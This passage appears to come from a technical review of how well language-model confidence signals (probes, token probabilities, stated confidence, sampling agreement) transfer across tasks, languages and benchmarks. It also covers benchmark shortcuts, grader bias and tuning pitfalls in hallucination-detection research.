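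Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction does not extend to mathematical reasoning, and the GSM8K results support this. But the direction worked on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the best of the six models solved only 44.3%, which suggests that the models answered without writing out the steps. The result may therefore not apply to models that reason before answering. One exception in the table is Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction.

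Yang and colleagues similarly report that their probes of expected accuracy worked reasonably well on other datasets in the same domain, but not consistently when moved between domains such as facts and mathematics.

### New programming languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares several signals on code, using software tests to label each program as correct or incorrect. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem, then read every program and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct.

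The token-probability score is the probability of "Yes", a version of P(True). The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict. Another method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), also looks for a direction in the hidden states, but it uses pairs of programs for the same problem, one passing and one failing. To change the programming language, the researchers used 454 problems from LiveCodeBench in Python, C++ and Java. They fitted each method on problems in one language and tested it on different problems in another.

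The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

| | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |

The token score barely changes, mostly because of how the comparison is set up. Both columns average over the same three languages, and the only fitted number is a temperature, so with a fixed temperature the two values would be identical. The result therefore shows only that fitting the temperature on the wrong language could do little harm, and the score may still work better in some languages than in others.

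The probe loses 0.088 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.166 for gpt-oss. It still leads the token score by 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, though that lead is not statistically significant, and the two are level for gpt-oss. LAT keeps a statistically significant lead for Qwen3-Coder but falls behind for gpt-oss.

The verdicts came without reasoning, which puts gpt-oss at a disadvantage because it is a reasoning model. When Campos and colleagues let it reason about 498 programs, the AUROC of its "Yes" probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The reasoning typically took about 1,100 tokens per program.

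#### Ranking problems and ranking programs

These values are pooled: they compare every passing program with every failing one, whatever problem each belongs to. The researchers also computed AUROC within problems, using only pairs of programs for the same problem. If problem $i$ has $r_i$ passing and $f_i$ failing programs, the share of pooled pairs that come from the same problem is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i f_i}{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\sum_i f_i\right)}$$

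If every problem has the same number of programs, this share is at most 1 divided by the number of problems, or about 0.6% for 178 problems. A method can therefore have a high pooled AUROC even if it can't choose between two programs for the same problem.

In a new language, the methods had pooled AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81, but only 0.58 to 0.64 within problems. For Qwen3-Coder in the same language, a probe on the last token of the problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.891. Its AUROC within problems was 0.514, close to chance, as one would expect of a score computed before the model had written any code.

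The same kind of probe did learn some differences between programs for the same problem when it read gpt-oss's hidden state at the end of the code. Its AUROC within problems was 0.781 in the same language but 0.623 in a new one. Such scores are more useful for choosing which problems need testing than for picking the best of ten programs. Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness on factual questions, where most methods gave answers with different meanings much the same score.

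### Looking for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer

An ordinary probe can use any pattern that correlates with correctness in its training data, including patterns that have no effect on the model's answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead look for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. They expect that part to stay informative when irrelevant details of the question change.

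To find it, they copy part of the hidden state from one run of the model, the source, into another, the base:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace, with six dimensions in the code study. Training adjusts $R$ until the base run gives the answer implied by the source's value. A program can then score a new question in two ways. Counterfactual simulation copies the part of the question's hidden state that lies in the subspace into runs on several checked examples, and measures how reliably the expected answer follows. A value probe classifies the answer directly from the subspace, and the score is how clearly the state belongs to one answer.

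Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks with ten changes, such as typos, new languages and rephrased instructions. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC for eight of the ten changes. On a task where the model decides whether a price lies in a given range, changing the currency format lowered an ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's from 0.907 to 0.856. But all ten changes left the task itself the same, and counterfactual simulation requires a description of how the model solves the task. On MMLU, whose subjects have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, it did no better than token probabilities on the original questions.

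Campos and colleagues got mixed results when they applied both methods to code. They predicted whether a program was right and, separately, whether the model's verdict on it was right, as it is when the model rejects a broken program. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe's AUROC on verdicts fell from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Averaged over the language pairs, the value probe was 0.042 ahead of the better of the two non-causal methods (the ordinary probe and the probability of the verdict), with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead on verdicts. Neither was ahead for either model at predicting whether the program was right.

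For Qwen3-Coder, the gain comes from the learned subspace. Value probes on random six-dimensional subspaces had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.61. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe on the learned subspace, despite 16 extra passes per program. But a subspace that controls the verdict doesn't necessarily show whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the value probe's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.58.

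### New types of task

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a separate correctness probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the others. Unlike the trivia directions, these probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer.

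The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors, which was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and below 0.5 for most other pairs. More similar probes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. The word "orthogonal" overstates how different the probes are, because two random weight vectors with 3,584 components would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore mean that two probes share a good deal.

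Another of their tests is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the angle between vectors. The best weighted sum of the probes for six tasks, with weights chosen using marked answers from the seventh, still did worse on the seventh task than a probe trained on it directly. Training a probe on a mixture of the other six tasks didn't solve the problem either. But a probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the separate probes, so one probe can cover several kinds of question if its training data include all of them.

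### New benchmarks

Changing the benchmark can change the topic, format and difficulty at once. AUROC may then fall only because answers in the new set are harder to rank, so the fair baseline is the AUROC of the same method fitted on the new set.

Campos and colleagues trained predictors on one coding benchmark and tested them on another, using LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe for program correctness trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.844 there and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. That was only 0.032 below the 0.688 reached by a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. The gap was larger in the other direction, where the probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, 0.147 below the probe trained there. The researchers describe program correctness as transferring between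 benchmarks, but no trained method beat the probability of "Yes" by more than 0.006 after the change.

Predictions about verdicts did not transfer reliably. For gpt-oss, the probe's score fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than chance. A likely explanation is how the models judge programs. On LiveCodeBench, about 80% of gpt-oss's programs pass, but it accepts only about 45% of all its programs. These rates and its accuracy as a judge imply that about 89% of its "Yes" verdicts are right, but only 27% of its "No" verdicts.

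A rule that gives every "Yes" high confidence and every "No" low confidence would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81 there. On BigCodeBench, "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often, and the rule would get about 0.48. Both values are close to the probe's, so the probe may have learned little more than which verdict the model had given. A value probe can't use this shortcut, because it scores how clear the verdict is and treats "Yes" and "No" alike.

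Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found even less transfer in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, where a model must answer, summarize or describe using only supplied text, and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. For Llama-2-7B, scores fell from 0.795 to 0.514 for a logistic regression on hidden states, from 0.749 to 0.552 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and from 0.732 to 0.516 for a detector called ReDeEP. ReDeEP has no trained weights, but its builder has to tune several settings on a dataset, and these can also fail to transfer. With Llama-3-8B on a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

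### Why some probes transfer and others do not

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both *No Answer Needed* and the study of seven tasks, probes transferred between sets of factual questions but not between factual questions and multi-step mathematics. Different sets of factual questions may all require the model to recall facts, so a sign of successful recall is useful across them. In a long calculation, the model can know every fact it needs and still make a mistake.

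The breadth of the training questions also matters. Cencerrado and colleagues trained directions on their narrower sets, and those transferred less consistently than the one trained on TriviaQA. A probe trained only on questions about Olympic medals can do well on them by learning which sports or years the model gets wrong, but that doesn't help with questions about cities.

Shortcuts in the training data explain some of the worst failures. Part of the 0.795 on RAGTruth came from recognizing the type of task, and the gpt-oss probe may have relied on the verdict. A method that relies on such shortcuts learns little that applies to new questions. Training on a different label can help. Semantic entropy probes, which predict disagreement between samples, did better on unfamiliar tasks than probes trained on correctness.

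### Calibration fitted to agreement

Recalibration normally requires marked answers, which an operator may not have for new questions. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between two responses as a substitute. The model answers each of several hundred questions twice. Let $B$ be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if not, let $S$ be the unknown rate at which new answers would match the first one, and let $U$ be any score computed from the first response. Then

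$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

A single match is a very noisy estimate of $S$, but averaging over many answers with similar scores removes most of the noise. Isotonic regression then converts each score to an expected rate of agreement, and scoring a new question takes only one response.

Agreement is not correctness. If $Z$ is the correctness label and $C$ the recalibrated score, the calibration gap has two parts:

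$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

More questions shrink the first part. They don't affect the second, which is large if the model often repeats its errors.

Zollo and colleagues applied this to the token probabilities of nine reasoning models and to a score from a linear classifier that predicts agreement from hidden states. The table gives the average ECE when the fitting and test questions come from the same dataset and when they come from different datasets of the same kind.

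| | Mathematics, same set → other set | Factual questions, same set → other set |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, unchanged | 0.102 → 0.101 | 0.293 → 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 → 0.135 | 0.401 → 0.398 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 0.045 → 0.140 | 0.094 → 0.180 |
| Hidden-state score, recalibrated on agreement | 0.046 → 0.095 | 0.119 → 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 → 0.035 | 0.144 → 0.141 |

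The three rows with nothing fitted hardly change, for the same reason that the token score hardly changed in the code study. On factual questions, recalibrated token probabilities had the lowest ECE of the single-response methods when the curve was fitted on the same set. But in mathematics, when the curve was fitted on the other set, their ECE was 0.140, against 0.101 for the unchanged probabilities. The same token probability evidently corresponds to a different rate of agreement in each set. The hidden-state score worsened less, but when it was fitted on the other mathematics set, its Brier score was 0.126, almost the same as the 0.127 of the unchanged probabilities.

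Changing the natural language harmed calibration less. On a multilingual set of mathematics problems, the researchers fitted the method on some of eight languages and tested it on the others. The ECE was 0.081 for recalibrated token probabilities and 0.076 for the hidden-state score, compared with 0.135 without recalibration and 0.045 for 100 samples.

The method needs no marked answers, so an operator can refit it on the new questions. In the study, token probabilities needed only two responses to each of 200 to 400 questions.

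Even a single fitted number can fail to transfer. In the price task of Huang and colleagues, a temperature of 2 improved the AUROC of token probabilities from 0.793 to 0.804 on the original prompts. When the currency format changed, it lowered the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.498. (Temperature keeps the order of the options within one question, but it can change which of two questions gets the higher score.)

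### Thresholds fixed in advance

Bakman and colleagues tested thresholds directly, and theirs is one of the few studies to put all four signals through the same change. They chose each threshold on 500 questions so that it would catch a target share $r^*$ of the wrong answers. They then measured the share $r$ that it caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and averaged the error over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of targets from 0 to 1:

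$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

The table gives this average recall error for Llama-3-8B, by the source of the 500 questions.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
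| Classifier on hidden states | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

When the thresholds were set on Natural Questions, another factual dataset, the hidden-state classifier had the smallest error in the table. When they were set on GSM8K, semantic entropy did best and the classifier's error was about twice as large. The threshold was the only fitted part of P(True), yet its error rose from 0.035 to 0.255. So a signal that needs no training can still need a new threshold for each kind of question.

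Stated confidence was inaccurate even with thresholds from TriviaQA itself, probably because the model used only a few values. If a score has a single value, a threshold can catch either all the wrong answers or none, and choosing whichever is closer to the target each time gives an average error of 0.25. GPT-4o-mini did better, with an error of 0.084 using thresholds from TriviaQA and 0.142 using thresholds from GSM8K.

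Recall depends only on the scores of the wrong answers, so these errors don't reflect changes in accuracy. An operator who sets a threshold to limit the error rate among the answers a system keeps, as in the opening example, has to deal with both these errors and changes in accuracy.

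## When a high score comes from the benchmark rather than the signal

Some of the detectors that failed on new datasets had done well on the old ones for reasons unrelated to confidence. A method gets a high AUROC if it picks up any difference between the answers labelled right and those labelled wrong. Some benchmarks used a language model to write deliberately wrong answers, so a method that recognizes their style will separate them from the right ones. Wrong answers may also be longer or come from questions on rarer topics.

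A confidence score can do better than chance on a benchmark by tracking only the date each question asks about. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters 784 questions, some about events after its training data ended. The model got 47.3% of the earlier questions right and 19.5% of the later ones. At these rates, a score based only on the date would have an AUROC of 0.66. Nearly all the later questions name a year, so a score could pick up the date from the wording.

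Kazei therefore compared each probe with four classifiers that used no hidden states, only features of the question such as its words and subject. For the Qwen model, the probe predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the best of the four, which is within the variation between data splits. For Llama 3.2 3B, on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, the gain was 21 to 25 points. The same kind of probe can thus depend mostly on information about the question in one model and on much more than that in another. The bag-of-words classifier in the Qwen2.5 audit and the prompt-length baseline for code serve the same purpose as Kazei's four classifiers.

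### PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the largest test of this problem. It covers 22 methods for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), six datasets and 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set), the text given to the model already contains a right and a wrong answer. According to the paper, the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that models wrote freely and that people or a judge model marked afterwards.

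As a control, they measured how closely each answer's wording matched the reference answer's, without using a language model. This similarity score alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treated a detector as suspect if its AUROC was within 0.05 of the control's.

The control's printed formula compares the wrong answer with the reference, which gives one number per question and can't separate the two answers, so the experiment presumably compared each answer with the reference. Detectors in use don't have the reference, so a high value shows that the wording differs, but not that a given detector relied on the difference. In a second, more direct test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

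The table gives the AUROC of some of the methods with Llama-3.3-70B, the only model tested with all 22. SAPLMA is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against ten samples.

| | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
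| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mean log probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and DRIFT consistently perform well. Both are probes trained on correctness labels, and they each averaged 0.879 on HaluBench across the 12 models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama, most methods that need no labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on HaluBench. But HaluBench may also have the wording problem. The control scores about 0.50 on freely written answers in one of the paper's figures, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table. If the table is right, wording could account for a good part of the 0.91.

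#### The dataset on which everything failed

According to the paper's text, every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied passages. The table has two scores outside that range, 0.78 for the variance method and 0.39 for a method called PRISM. The other scores are near chance. However, the test set had only 100 answers, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.06, so a weak signal would be hard to tell from no signal.

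Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got a very different result on the same benchmark. They had a separate model read the passages, the question and the finished answer, and trained a logistic regression on that model's averaged hidden states. Across four reading models, AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. The probes also scored between 0.77 and 0.88 within each of the three tasks, so recognizing the type of task doesn't explain the result. Length explains only some of it, with an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but close to chance on the other two tasks.

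The most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 marked answers and reduced each hidden state to 512 numbers, which shrank the gap between training and test AUROC from at least 0.087 to at most 0.013. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on about 400 answers with 49,164 numbers each, so their result is weak evidence about whether hidden states contain the signal.

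#### How much it counts against sampling

PARALLAX is weak evidence against sampling agreement. It includes probes that predict semantic entropy but doesn't report semantic entropy as a score. RAGTruth's answers came from six older models, so Llama's samples measure whether Llama would write the same thing, not how stable the original model's answer was. An appendix to PARALLAX also states that all generation used a temperature of 0, which would make the ten samples identical. That can't be true of every method, since the variance method would have had no variation to measure, but it leaves the SelfCheckGPT result in doubt.

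*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy on new answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average AUROC was 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral. Both are below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported but well above chance. For short factual answers, the direct tests of semantic entropy deserve more weight than PARALLAX.

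### Benchmarks that measure different things

A meta-study by Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sorts hallucination benchmarks by how the errors arose. Natural benchmarks such as RAGTruth collect errors that models made on an ordinary task. Semi-natural ones provoke errors, as PsiloQA does by withholding the passage a model needs. Synthetic ones such as HaluEval contain errors made on purpose. This lets researchers balance the kinds of error, but it can leave traces that a detector learns.

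The benchmarks also define errors differently. RAGTruth counts a true statement as an error if the supplied passages don't support it, while TriviaQA would count it as correct. An AUROC of 0.89 on RAGTruth and one of 0.79 on TriviaQA therefore measure different abilities, and the difference between them doesn't show which method is better.

When the task is to mark the wrong words in an answer, the same labels can get very different scores depending on how matches are counted. In their only experiment, Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's markings as the prediction and everything the other annotators marked as the reference, for 154 answers. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 when overlapping characters counted, and 0.75 by their own measure, which accepts any marking inside the reference. Their measure is lenient, since marking a single character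 in each wrong passage earns full credit.

They also conclude that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on a familiar benchmark but makes it transfer less well. This is a judgement from the literature, but it is consistent with how correctness probes performed on new datasets.

### When the score and the grader share a bias

The correctness label can be wrong too. Many studies have labelled answers using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that the sequence covers. If the reference is "1869", the answer "1869" scores 1. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" is also right, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and is labelled wrong at the usual thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5.

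Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what such errors do to AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

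With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same.

The ranking can change if the grader's errors and the score both depend on length. For example, a test might have 16 answers: four short and right, four long and right, four short and wrong, and four long and wrong, so that length is unrelated to correctness. Scorer L gives every short answer 0.9 and every long one 0.5, much as a product of token probabilities tends to favor short answers. Scorer M ignores length. It gives 0.9 to three of the four answers in each right group and one of the four in each wrong group, and 0.5 to the rest. The grader marks every long answer wrong and grades every short answer correctly.

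| | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer L (length only) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Scorer M (ignores length) | 0.75 | 0.67 |

M's measured performance drops by the amount the formula predicts with $a = 1$ and $b = 8/12$. L doesn't measure correctness, but it now outperforms M because the four right answers that the grader rejected are long, and L gives long answers low scores.

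Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Across four models and four question sets, they kept the answers and the eight confidence methods fixed and changed only the grader, and the ranking of the methods changed. Scores based on answer length alone were competitive under graders that compare wording or text embeddings, but came last when language models judged the answers. On 450 answers that four people had each marked, the language-model judges agreed with the human raters more closely than the other graders did.

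Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge model had large effects in *The Illusion of Progress* as well. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. (The paper calls the first a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower value. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.)

Length still did fairly well as a confidence score when the judge graded answers in that study, unlike in Santilli and colleagues' tests. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. One reason may be that the study counted refusals as wrong answers, and "I don't know" sentences tend to be longer than a name or a date. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which probably left less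 variation in length.

Counting refusals as errors can inflate the scores of other methods too. Kim and colleagues found that detection methods flag answers that express uncertainty more often than they flag confident errors. A method can therefore get a high AUROC on a test set with many refusals even if it misses most of the errors that would mislead a reader. Kim and colleagues also audited conference papers on hallucination and found that only 23% distinguished detecting errors from estimating uncertainty.

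### Choices that researchers can tune

A researcher who tries several versions of any method and reports the best one is fitting the method to the test set. Critics usually accuse probes of overfitting because probes have weights to fit, but the other three methods can be overfitted in this way too.

| Choice | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
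| Prompt | The text in front of the answer | The wording of the request and the scale | The prompt for the samples and for any judge model | The text the model has read at that position |
| Temperature | Only for recalibration | Only if the program samples several estimates | Always | Only if the training labels come from samples |
| Layer | – | – | – | Always |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
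| Other | How to combine the tokens | The number assigned to each phrase | The number of samples and the matching rule | The token position and the penalty on large weights |

The threshold doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect accuracy and selective risk. The other choices can affect both.

Suppose a researcher tests eight prompts for stated confidence on about 200 answers. Each prompt has a true AUROC of 0.65, and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average 0.71. In practice the prompts are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the highest score is inflated less.

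A large test set reduces the problem. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their 2,700 test answers. To measure how much picking the best one inflated the score, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the answers and scored it on the other half. AUROC was only 0.002 higher on the half used for choosing. Few comparisons in this field use that many answers.

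### Controls that would make a result credible

A text-only baseline is a fair control only if it gets the same training answers as the method and about as much tuning. A trained classifier that reads the question and answer is a fairer control than similarity to a reference answer, which no detector has. Kazei points out that picking the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines gives the probe a small lead even when the hidden states add nothing.

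Shuffling the labels shows how much of a score comes from searching for the best layer or prompt. The researcher assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including that search. If the best version scores 0.56 on random labels, a real score of 0.58 means little. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels and did not retrain the probe. Any method averages 0.5 under that test, including one that relies entirely on wording.

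All answers to one question should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe can learn which questions are easy and use this to score other answers to the same questions. The split can also push a score below chance, which may explain the score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that the score is low because popular myths produce little variance, but a classifier trained on that dataset should have learned this pattern. Their version of TruthfulQA has a right and a wrong answer to each of 817 questions. They describe balancing the split by label but don't mention keeping each pair together. If both answers to a question shared the same ten samples, the classifier would often have been tested on numbers it had seen in training with the opposite label.

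Testing on a held-out dataset exposes shortcuts that work throughout a single benchmark. Probes that score well on one dataset can do much worse on another. In Kazei's study, the correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label when he moved it between datasets without refitting, but the leads of the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed.

A second grader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade answers, including its own, and then had a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search regrade all 784. The second grader was stricter, but the probes he checked still beat the word-based baseline. Santilli and colleagues warn that errors in the confidence scores and the grades can be correlated if one model produces both, and they recommend checking any grading model against human labels before using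 it on a new task.
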